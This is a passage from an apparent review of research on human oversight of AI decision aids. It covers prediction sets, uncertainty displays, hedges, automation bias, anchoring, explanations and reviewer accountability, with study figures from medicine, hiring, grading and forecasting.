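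The meaning of a frequency-dot display depends on its caption. Riley and colleagues give two wordings, one referring to 100 people "with the same characteristics as you" and the other to 100 people with the same estimated risk. The second group may include people of very different ages and with different illnesses who have the same score.

A list with a fixed number of candidates does not show how uncertain the model is about each case. In one image task in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), lists of three labels contained the right one 95 per cent of the time. Conformal lists, which vary in length, did so 94.1 per cent of the time with an average of 1.68 labels.

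Verbal hedges can express doubts that are hard to quantify. Fygenson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who trusts a model less because it ignores the season. But readers may disagree about what "medium confidence" means, and nobody can check its calibration without first assigning it a frequency.

### Whether a coverage guarantee helps anyone decide

Hullman and colleagues argue that coverage guarantees do not give decision-makers what they need. In standard decision theory, a person weights the harm of each action under each possible outcome by that outcome's probability, then picks the action with the lowest expected harm. A prediction set lists possible outcomes without giving the probability of each.

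Suppose the doctor in the skin example can treat the patient at home or refer them to a specialist. Home treatment does 2 units of harm if the patient has eczema, 4 if it is psoriasis or ringworm, and 100 if it is melanoma. Referral does 6 units of harm whatever the diagnosis. With all four probabilities, the expected harm of home treatment is 7.7 units, most of it from melanoma, so the doctor should refer. A doctor who sees only "eczema, psoriasis" might reasonably choose home treatment, because it does at most 4 units of harm with either diagnosis.

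Doctors may also use the same list differently. One might check whether it includes their own first guess, while another might consider only the listed diagnoses or treat them all as equally likely. Hullman and colleagues find no single best way to use the list for someone who wants the lowest average harm, and note that people sometimes mistake the 90 per cent for the chance that this particular list contains the correct diagnosis.

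The best reply is *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), published a month earlier. Kiyani and colleagues agree that calibrated probabilities suit people who want the best average result. But some people would rather have a result they can count on, such as the lowest limit on harm that will hold 90 per cent of the time. Kiyani and colleagues prove that a well-designed set gives these people all the information they need. The best rule is then to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. In the example, that is home treatment, at 4 against 6. But the design of the set must take the harms into account, so an ordinary conformal set may not be the best one.

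This form of caution ignores how bad things get in the remaining 10 per cent of cases, where the melanoma is. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, show that someone who cares about expected harm should judge each action by

worst harm inside the set + α × (worst harm outside − worst harm inside)

Here α is the allowed error rate, and the second term counts only when the harm outside the set is greater than the harm inside it. Home treatment now scores 4 + 0.1 × 96 = 13.6 and referral still scores 6, so the doctor refers the patient. But the rule would give the same answer if the model's estimated chance of melanoma were one in 10,000, because the set does not show that probability.

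An institution with well-calibrated probabilities should therefore show them, at least next to the list. Prediction sets are useful in practice because good probabilities can be hard to get. Hullman and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of possible answers, whereas the skin clinic needed only 99 cases for its coverage guarantee.

In bail and many other settings, the decision affects the outcome, since supervision may change whether a defendant returns to court. An analyst could build one prediction set for release with supervision and another for release without it, each with 90 per cent coverage. If the judge chooses whichever option has the more reassuring set, the judge will disproportionately pick sets that are reassuring by mistake. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore requires the sets to cover the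 outcome of the action the decision-maker chooses.

Hullman and colleagues also object that a displayed probability or set can leave out information that only the reviewer has. If the doctor learns that a mark on the skin has doubled in size in a month, the model's 5 per cent probability of melanoma may be far too low for this patient, even if it is right on average for patients with similar photographs. A reviewer without such information can usually do no better than follow a well-calibrated model, so the displayed uncertainty is least complete where the reviewer has most to add. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes merging the person's list of candidates with the machine's into a single set. Like the hybrid confirmation tree, this requires the person to judge first.

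## What uncertainty displays do to people's decisions

An uncertainty display can affect people's trust in a machine, their reliance on its advice and the correctness of their decisions. Experimenters usually measure trust with a rating scale, reliance by how often people follow the advice, and correctness by checking final decisions against known answers. These measures may not change together. A reviewer who loses trust and rejects more advice will catch more of the machine's errors but also overturn more of its right answers, so only correctness shows whether a display improves review. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, displays of the machine's confidence made no significant difference to how well people and machines performed together, though this result averages over very different displays and tasks.

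### The case for showing no verdict

A screen could show the probability of an outcome without recommending a decision. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) uses an economic model to show why this might help. In the model, people treat a recommendation as a default and expect to suffer personally if they depart from it and things go wrong, as a doctor might fear a malpractice suit.

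If a needless test does harm *n*, a missed illness does harm *m* and the doctor expects extra blame *b* for missing an illness against advice, the doctor will skip a recommended test only when the chance of illness is at most

n/(n + m + b)

Suppose *n* is 1 and *m* is 9. Without blame, the cut-off is 10 per cent. If *b* is 10, it drops to 5 per cent. A doctor who puts the risk at 7 per cent, after examining the patient and considering the program's advice, will then order a test that does more harm than good on average.

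McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation leads to worse decisions than none, because people stop acting on what they alone know. If a doctor can already see the probability, a recommendation adds no information and can only distort the decision. But removing the recommendation may not be enough, because a doctor who sees a high score may take it as an instruction to test. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore suggest withholding scores near the cut-off, where the scores are least useful for deciding what to do. A system that has to give recommendations could return "don't know" in such cases.

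This argument is theoretical. It assumes that doctors know how reliable the program and their own information are and combine the two correctly. In the ten datasets Berger and colleagues analysed, people rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them, so too much deference was not their main problem. However, they faced no lawsuits, and fear of blame might make real doctors and judges more deferential.

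### Lists that grow when the machine is unsure

A prediction set with several candidates also gives no single answer. Cresswell and colleagues tested such sets in a randomised trial with 450 people and preregistered main comparisons. Participants either named an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, identified the emotion in an online comment, or decided what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the machine's three most likely answers, and 50 saw conformal sets calibrated to contain the right answer about as often as the lists of three. Participants knew this rate but did not see which candidate the machine ranked highest.

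People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with lists of three on every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. On the online comments, they got 59.1 per cent right, compared with 55.4 per cent for people with lists of three. They beat people without help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations, but were not consistently faster. On average, they also relied on the sets sensibly, picking an answer from the set about as often as it contained the right one.

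The gain was largest when the set held only one answer, which in effect told people the machine's choice. The trial is therefore better evidence for telling people when the machine's confidence is high than for hiding its preferred answer. Larger sets also reduced accuracy, from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent, when Cresswell and colleagues gave another 50 people sets of emotions averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49. They had not planned this comparison in advance.

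On two of the three tasks, people with conformal sets still did worse than the machine's first choice alone. On the comments, the first choice was right 67.2 per cent of the time, about eight percentage points more than people with the sets. No group saw only the first choice, with or without a percentage, so the trial cannot show whether a set is better than a single answer.

### Probabilities beside an answer

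Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did include a group that saw only the AI's answer, but compared it with a group shown probabilities instead of sets. In one experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 worked out the missing panel in visual puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. Unaided people scored 24.6 per cent, while the four groups that saw the AI's answer scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent. The group that also saw the probability of each option scored highest, but its lead over the other three AI groups could easily be chance. Its members rated their display clearer than the groups with explanations rated theirs, but not significantly more trustworthy.

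In another experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test, again with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. The table shows three of the four groups.

| What people saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
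| Answer and the AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw probabilities corrected more of the AI's errors but followed fewer of its right answers, with both rates changing by 7.5 points. Because the AI was right more often than wrong, accuracy fell slightly, but the drop is too small to mean much with 20 people in each group. Written explanations helped a lot on this task but not on the visual puzzles, and Cohen and colleagues conclude that designers should match the kind of support to the task. However, the two experiments also used different AI models, which may explain part of the difference.

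People in the puzzle experiment did not use all the useful information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next, and had otherwise kept the person's answer. They did this calculation after the experiment, so it may overstate how well the rule works. But an institution might get more out of its probabilities by using them to decide which cases a person should settle than by displaying them on every case.

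An experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) helps to explain why people gain so little from confidence scores. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports that the scores made people more willing to accept high-confidence advice than low-confidence advice, as a designer would want. But their decisions did not improve, because people also struggled with the cases where the machine was unsure.

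Better calibration may not change people's behaviour either. Nizri and colleagues showed 150 people rain forecasts and asked how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Another 175 people said how likely they were to approve a loan, before and after seeing the machine's prediction. Everyone saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibrating the rain model cut the average gap between the forecast chance of rain and how often it rained from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points. But calibration did not noticeably change people's trust or how closely their decisions tracked the predictions on either task.

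This is unsurprising, since nobody could detect a nine-point gap from 20 cases. Calibration may still be useful. If people follow a calibrated score as closely as a miscalibrated one, they should make better decisions with the calibrated one, but Nizri and colleagues did not compare how often the decisions were right.

### Hedges, bands and captions

Many chatbots express uncertainty in words. In a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, people were less confident in answers with hedges such as "I'm not sure" and less likely to accept them. By the break-even rule, such a general drop in acceptance helps only if the machine is wrong often enough.

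Poelitz and colleagues tested whether hedges work better when they appear in the right places. They used recordings in which a person who could not see an AI's board told it which puzzle pieces to place. The AI picked the right piece only about 36 per cent of the time. They split 210 people into five groups, who judged the placements and said whether they would accept them or step in. The fifth group, which is not in the table, could see the board.

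| What people saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the AI seemed (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Message and a description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| Same, with hedges on about half of the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| Same, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% | 57 |

Both kinds of hedge made the AI seem about equally unsure, but people became much better at telling right placements from wrong ones only when the researchers put the hedges on known errors. A real system cannot do this, because its errors are not known in advance. When the hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, 69 per cent of them fell on wrong placements, which is little better than chance, since about 64 per cent of all placements were wrong.

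People accepted 49 per cent of the correct placements that were wrongly hedged, compared with 87 per cent when the same placements were shown without a hedge. They also accepted 62 per cent of the errors that had no hedge, compared with 56 per cent in the group that never saw hedges, perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as reassurance. These differences are uncertain, and overall the group with AI-placed hedges did not do significantly worse than the group that saw only descriptions.

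One problem with visual displays of uncertainty is that they can make people less confident in their decisions. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts, read forecasts of patients' care needs and staff absences. Adding a shaded band around each forecast reduced their average confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 on a seven-point scale. Trust did not change significantly, and neither did their ability to pick out the days when the plan needed changing, which was almost perfect with or without the band.

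The staff often misread the bands, so their drop in confidence is unlikely to have been a healthy correction of overconfidence. When Rollwagen and colleagues asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, average scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.50, where 1 is perfect, although a button on the screen explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty. The experiment is limited because the researchers constructed the bands by hand, 16 people are too few to rule out a modest effect, and the questions tested how well people read a forecast, not how well they staffed a ward. Some formats may be easier to use. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a skin cancer screening experiment by Cao and colleagues in which stating uncertainty as a frequency helped people adjust their reliance more appropriately.

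A short caption can mislead people, even though it spares them from having to read an uncertainty band. Fygenson and colleagues asked 296 members of the public to play an electricity operator deciding whether to cut the power before high winds could start a fire. Each chart showed a wind forecast, sometimes with a caption saying that expert forecasters had high or low confidence in it. The payments made cutting the power worthwhile if the chance of dangerous wind was above 35 per cent.

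"High confidence" captions made little difference. "Low confidence" captions made people more likely to cut the power when the chance was 25 per cent, and less likely when it was 50 or 75 per cent. All three changes were in the wrong direction, because the payments depended only on the charted forecast. In real life an expert's doubts may well be worth heeding, but an operator cannot tell from such a caption whether the true risk is higher or lower than the forecast.

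In two further experiments, each with over 300 people, the researchers added icons to the captions or changed the look of the forecast itself. Several of these designs had similar effects. Participants associated red, yellow and green icons with danger much more strongly than blurred or transparent ones, so an operator who looks only at the icon could mistake red, which means "low confidence", for a warning of high winds.

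### When a display helps

Much of this evidence makes sense if one asks whether the reviewer or the machine is more likely to be right about the cases that a display marks as uncertain. The machine in the earlier example is 97.5 per cent accurate on 800 easy cases and 60 per cent accurate on 200 hard ones. Suppose reviewers accept every unmarked recommendation and decide the marked cases themselves.

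| Cases marked as uncertain | Machine's accuracy on them | Reviewers' accuracy on them | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| The 200 hard cases | 60% | 75% | 93% |
| The 200 hard cases | 60% | 50% | 88% |
| 200 cases at random | 90% | 75% | 87% |

Marking the hard cases changes reviewers' reliance in the same way whether they are 75 or 50 per cent accurate on those cases, but it improves decisions only when they are 75 per cent accurate. Zhang and colleagues' participants were like the weaker reviewers, because the cases that were difficult for the machine were also difficult for them. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, the AI's hedges were closer to random marking. A display that prompts people to rely on themselves therefore helps only if it marks cases where they are more accurate than the machine.

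A display can also help by showing people when to defer to the machine. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, people without help made more mistakes on the items for which the machine produced larger conformal sets, so larger sets did not generally mark cases where people had an advantage. The main benefit came from the single-answer sets, which showed people when the machine was likely to be right. This works only if the machine's confidence is justified. People with conformal sets tended to do worse than people without help on some kinds of object that the machine recognised badly, such as bandages and batteries.

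Before building a display, an institution that has past cases with known answers can test whether a low confidence score justifies overruling the machine. It can group the cases by the machine's confidence score and, in each group, compare the machine's accuracy with that of reviewers who have not seen its answer. If the reviewers are less accurate even in the lowest-confidence group, a low score alone is not a good reason to overrule the machine. Reviewers may still have a good reason if they have information about the case that the machine lacks.

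In that situation, showing what the machine has done may help more than showing its confidence. In Poelitz and colleagues' experiment, a description of the piece the AI had chosen cut acceptance of wrong placements by 21 points and left acceptance of correct ones almost unchanged. The description let people compare the AI's choice with the instruction it had received, but included no information about uncertainty.

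### Overstating confidence on purpose

A display that overstates an AI's confidence can sometimes improve people's decisions. In experiments by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), summarised by Nizri and colleagues, people made more accurate decisions, and felt more confident in them, when an AI appeared more certain than it was.

This is probably because people tend to give good advice too little weight. In Berger and colleagues' ten datasets, people and machines disagreed in about 34 of every 100 cases, and the machine was right in 21 of those. If exaggeration made people accept the machine's answer 20 percentage points more often in every disagreement, they would gain 4.2 right decisions per 100 cases and lose 2.6. The same exaggeration would do harm if the machine were usually wrong in disagreements.

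Nizri and colleagues tried a more systematic adjustment based on prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice in which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. On the curve the researchers used, a stated 90 per cent counts for about 79 per cent in people's decisions, and a stated 10 per cent for about 17. The researchers therefore raised high probabilities and lowered low ones before displaying them. In both the rain and the loan tasks, people's decisions then tracked the predictions significantly more closely than with calibrated scores. People's stated trust did not change, so measuring trust alone would not have revealed the effect.

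Adjusting the displayed probabilities helps reviewers who distort them by the average amount, but it misleads those who read them correctly. Suppose a doctor takes the numbers at face value and refers every patient whose risk is at least 15 per cent. If the display showed a patient's 17 per cent risk as 10 per cent, the doctor would wrongly send that patient home. Telling reviewers about the adjustment would be more honest, but they might then correct for it themselves and cancel the benefit.

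Exaggerating reliability also makes human review a weaker safeguard against rare disasters, because the 2.6 lost decisions in the calculation above are all machine errors that people would otherwise have caught. A reviewer who approves a harmful recommendation because the screen overstated its reliability can hardly be held responsible for the result.

Institutions that want people to accept more good advice could instead show them the machine's track record. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that the accuracy people observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted a machine's predictions than its stated confidence did.

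## Why reviewers let wrong advice through and reject right advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it. For example, a benefits officer might stop a payment because the system flagged fraud, even though the payslips on file match the claim. A reviewer makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the system did not flag, such as a visible tumour.

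Under-reliance, the rejection of right advice, is also easy to find. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, cardiologists read heart scans for a dangerous narrowing of a valve. Without help, they misdiagnosed 20.6 per cent of the severe cases in a selected set. An AI system identified every severe case that independent experts had confirmed, but the cardiologists' diagnoses changed little with its help, especially those of the most experienced readers.

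The same person can make both mistakes. In the heart-sound study by Schlicker and colleagues described earlier, participants rejected 10 to 21 per cent of the AI system's right answers while it was still 90 per cent accurate, depending on how many of its wrong ones they caught. In the last block, when the system was always wrong, the same people accepted more than 40 per cent of its answers. A general warning to trust the system less might have helped them in that block, but it would probably have led them to reject more right answers earlier on.

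### Starting from someone else's answer

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which people judged defendants with help from what they believed was an AI system. Some saw its advice before judging and others afterwards. Wrong advice affected people's judgements, particularly when they saw it before judging.

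Anchoring can occur even when the right answer is obvious. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the teachers only had to count. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and the others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly labelled the mark as a colleague's or an AI system's.

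| Error in the proposed mark | Average remaining error, "colleague" label | Average remaining error, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Three points too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Three points too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Even when teachers thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, they removed on average only a little over half of the three-point error. They left more of it in place when they thought an AI system had given the mark. The difference in the table is 14 per cent, or 22 per cent after adjusting for differences between the teachers. For lenient marks, the label made no reliable difference. Some teachers probably read carelessly, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity, but carelessness should have affected the results for both labels about equally.

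The reason for the asymmetry is less clear. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to teachers' belief that a harsh AI grader was competent. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague whether the marks were harsh or lenient, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after marking, so they may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just done. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give some reason to doubt that familiarity with technology makes someone a better reviewer.

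### Accepting advice that fits a prior belief

Reviewers may also be more likely to accept advice that fits a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. People were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made the civil servants more alert to the danger.

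Professional hunches can also affect which advice reviewers accept. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime-prediction system, and they trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own intuition. This habit can protect against bad advice when the intuition is sound. But a prejudiced officer will tend to accept errors that agree with the prejudice and reject correct advice that contradicts it. An institution that bought the system to reduce bias would then benefit little from it.

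An overall override rate can hide unequal treatment of different groups. Suppose an agency's officers override 10 per cent of fraud flags overall, but 15 per cent for one ethnic group and 5 per cent for another. Unless the flags are less accurate for the first group, its members are getting protection that the second group's members are not. To find out, the agency would have to compare how often officers override wrong flags (the catch rate) and correct flags (the false override rate) in each group.

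### Less effort when the machine is usually right

Checking takes effort, and the more reliable the machine, the less often that effort is worthwhile. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes this with a simple model of a recruiter. Suppose a right decision is worth ten times the effort of checking a candidate. The recruiter will then check only if, given the machine's signal, the candidate has a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being good. A more precise machine puts more candidates outside that range, so the recruiter checks fewer.

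In the model, checking always reveals the truth. Decisions are therefore perfect with a useless machine, because the recruiter checks everyone, and with a perfect one, because nobody needs checking. With machines in between, some errors get through, so a better machine can lead to worse decisions. This conclusion depends on people being very accurate when they try. If the machine is more reliable than people at their best, it matters less that they try less hard.

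Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications. The applications came from real survey data that included test scores, so the right answers were known. One group had no AI and the others had systems of different quality. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was, practised with it on eight applications and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The table shows estimates for the 32 applications after the practice.

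| Accuracy of the AI | AI's advice followed | Time per application | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75 per cent system spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 per cent system, a difference too large to be chance. It is much less certain that the extra time led to better decisions. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be chance. Recruiters with the weaker system also scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that took their confidence into account as well, but this result was on the border of statistical significance.

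"Falling asleep" is also a questionable description of the recruiters whose AI was right 85 per cent of the time. They spent almost as long on each application as recruiters without AI. They were right 74 per cent of the time and would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation, so their main mistake was rejecting good advice. Recruiters with the near-perfect system rejected 15 per cent of its recommendations, although they had been told that it was right in over 99 per cent of cases.

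The catch rates implied by the table are hard to believe. Recruiters with the 75 per cent system would have caught about 95 per cent of its errors, although recruiters without AI were right only 72 per cent of the time. The shares of advice followed may therefore be unreliable. The comparison with the machine does not depend on them, because it uses only the accuracy of the recruiters and the AI. A firm with the 85 per cent system would have made better decisions by letting it decide alone than by giving either imperfect system to a recruiter. Dell'Acqua's suggestion that a weaker AI may be the better choice applies only if the firm has already decided to keep a person in the process.

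### Not finding out who was right

Reviewers could correct these habits if they learned how their overrides turned out, but often they learn the results of only some. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) analyses a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends whether to perform biopsies. A biopsy shows whether the patient had cancer, so if the doctor rejects a recommendation to perform one, nobody finds out whether the machine was right. This is the selective labels problem again, but here the reviewer's own decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

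Suppose the machine recommends 100 biopsies and the doctor rejects 30, of which six would have found cancer. Those six cancers may go undetected for years, and may then be found at another hospital. Of the 70 biopsies the doctor performs, 40 find nothing. The doctor knows of 40 false alarms and no misses, and may reasonably conclude that the machine recommends too many biopsies.

De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that such a doctor may never settle whether the machine is better, and may keep overruling it from time to time. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both work, explains that repeated overruling therefore need not come from a dislike of algorithms. The proof concerns an idealised doctor, so it does not show how common the problem is, but it suggests that experience alone may not cure under-reliance, however carefully people reason.

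In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested what people do when they get no feedback. They asked 292 people, many of them students at a Swiss technical university, to predict American school pupils' rankings in a maths test from nine facts about each pupil. Participants could get estimates from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit whatever estimate they received, while the other could change it first.

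Letting people change the model's estimates raised the share of choices in its favour from 66 to 73 per cent but made the final predictions slightly worse. People changed 63 per cent of the estimates, and the average error rose from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. They were nevertheless more confident in their predictions than people who could not change the estimates, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100 instead of 41.

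Reviewers also changed the estimates with the largest errors slightly less often than the others (60 per cent compared with 64 per cent), and when they did change them, they made smaller changes. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers did not work as an "emergency brake". However, the reviewers had only the same nine facts as the model, so they could not have foreseen that a pupil would do far better than those facts suggested. The experiment is good evidence against adding a reviewer who has no more information than the model, but it did not test reviewers who have more.

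People were as likely to change the model's estimate as another person's, and their changes to the other person's estimate were only about 0.9 percentiles larger. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no special deference to algorithms either, and Goulas and colleagues found such deference only for harsh marks. Much of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a tendency to go along with advice from anyone. If so, replacing the machine with a human adviser would not solve the problem.

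### Whether explanations help

An explanation can help a reviewer find a flaw in the machine's reasoning, but it can also persuade the reviewer that a wrong answer is right. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) is an early account of a field experiment that tested written explanations at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for solutions to social problems. Evaluators screened real entries without AI help, with a language model's recommendation to pass or reject, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

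People made better decisions with bare recommendations than alone, but recommendations with rationales brought no such improvement, according to a summary of the 2026 results in *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026). The consultancy Okoone reports that the 228 evaluators agreed with the model about 75 per cent of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without a rationale, and 54 per cent when they did not. Rationales mainly affected rejections, leading evaluators to turn down substantially more entries that a panel of four experts considered worth advancing.

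As with the Greek teachers, people were too willing to accept a harsh judgement. A rejection may be easier to justify, especially when the machine has already written the reasons for it. One weakness of the experiment is that "right" means agreement with the four experts, and nobody knows how the rejected entries would have done.

These results seem to conflict with the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which associated explanations with larger gains over people working alone. But that analysis compared results across different experiments, so the experiments with explanations may also have had easier tasks or better AI. MIT Solve's evaluators saw the same recommendations with and without a rationale, which is a fairer test of what the rationale adds.

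How much explanations help may also depend on the task. In the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, written explanations greatly improved people's answers to logic questions but not to visual puzzles. A reader can check each step of a logical argument against the question, but an evaluator has no such way to test a fluent prediction that a young project will fail. Even where checking is possible, explanations can do more harm than good, as they did in some situations in a *Nature Medicine* study, reported by DHInsights (2026), in which family doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions from photographs.

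*Innovating with Generative AI* suggests withholding rationales altogether when people screen early ideas. That would suit a competition, but a court or welfare office usually has to give reasons to the person affected. An untested compromise is to show the rationale only after the reviewer has recorded a decision and the evidence for it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing technique because it makes people think about the case themselves. Agudo and colleagues' results suggest that it should reduce anchoring.

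In the heart-sound study, Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to classify each recording before seeing the AI's advice, after which they could change their answer. The other 24 saw the advice first. The researchers expected the first group to catch errors better, but judging first brought no overall benefit. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who judged first scored 52 per cent and those who saw the advice first scored 65 per cent.

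The gap may be due to chance, since each group was small, but the study does not support the remedy. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Participants in the judge-first group did this often enough to end up less accurate than before they saw the advice.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that these participants doubted themselves more readily than the machine. Over the 40 recordings, their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, although their unaided accuracy did not decline. The researchers had told everyone that the system was 96 per cent accurate, so participants who kept disagreeing with it had some reason to doubt their own hearing. Even when asked directly whether the system had changed, only 37.5 per cent said it had become less reliable.

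Having people judge a case before they see the machine's advice may therefore work better if they cannot simply revise their answers afterwards. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a second person settles any disagreement between the first person and the machine, so the first person cannot give way to the machine. A cheaper option would be to let reviewers revise their answers only if they can point to something in the case that they had overlooked. Neither Schlicker and colleagues nor Agudo and colleagues tested such a rule.

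### Warnings and practice on known errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people classified samples with help from a biased AI, and those warned that the AI makes mistakes picked up less of its bias. In one of the experiments, 93 per cent of the warned group said afterwards that they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 per cent of the unwarned group. However, the groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ reliably (24.4 per cent for the warned group and 20.5 per cent for the unwarned group).

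People who accepted more of the biased advice tended to find the AI more helpful. If an institution judges its review process by asking reviewers whether they like the tool, the best ratings may therefore come from the reviewers who check its advice least.

General lessons about AI may be less effective than a specific warning. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online training module, cites a preprint by Puppart and Aru in which, according to its title, a short course in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. A warning that makes people reject more advice, right and wrong alike, would not be much better, because it would replace automation bias with under-reliance.

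Practice with feedback should be more useful, because people can learn what a wrong recommendation looks like. But Dell'Acqua's recruiters had such practice, and those with the near-perfect system still rejected 15 per cent of its advice. Eight practice applications may have been too few, because a recruiter would see on average about one error from a system that was 85 per cent accurate, and probably none from the near-perfect one.

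Trainers can work around this by choosing cases in which they know the machine was wrong. In the visual search research described earlier, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more targets but also raised false alarms. So a trainer should mix in right recommendations that look odd, and measure whether reviewers get better at telling right from wrong recommendations, not just whether they override more often, which could come from suspicion alone.

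### Making reviewers answer for their decisions

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission on a simulated flight task when they expected to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability gives people a reason to check the other instruments even when the automatic aid seems reliable.

Paying reviewers for accuracy is a weaker version of the same idea. Dell'Acqua's recruiters and the participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment could all earn a bonus for accuracy, yet both groups still made good advice worse. Neither experiment had a comparison group without a bonus, so the bonuses may have helped somewhat. But a bonus cannot give reviewers information missing from the file or show them which overrides were mistakes.

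The wrong kind of accountability could make review worse. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, people who expect extra blame for departing from a recommendation follow it too often. A hospital that investigates only the overrides that went badly would create this incentive. To avoid it, the hospital would also have to investigate cases where a doctor accepted bad advice.

Some reviewers may also avoid learning about problems they could be responsible for. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which people acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to see why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. If the law or the employer expects reviewers to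 look for discrimination, the explanation should not be optional.

Goulas and colleagues recommend designing grading tools that signal competence and accountability, so that teachers examine the tools' output as critically as they would a colleague's work. But in their own analysis, teachers who considered an AI grader competent and responsible were more likely to let its harsh marks stand. It would be safer to tell teachers how often the tool marks too harshly and how often too leniently, and that the final mark is their responsibility.

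Some failures are also hard for an individual reviewer to notice, because a doctor who sees a few wrong recommendations cannot easily tell bad luck from a broken system. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share the responsibility, since they can monitor results across many patients. If a system that usually flags 8 per cent of heart recordings suddenly flags 2 per cent, a technician tracking the rate may notice before any doctor does.

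## Overrides in courts, child protection and university admissions

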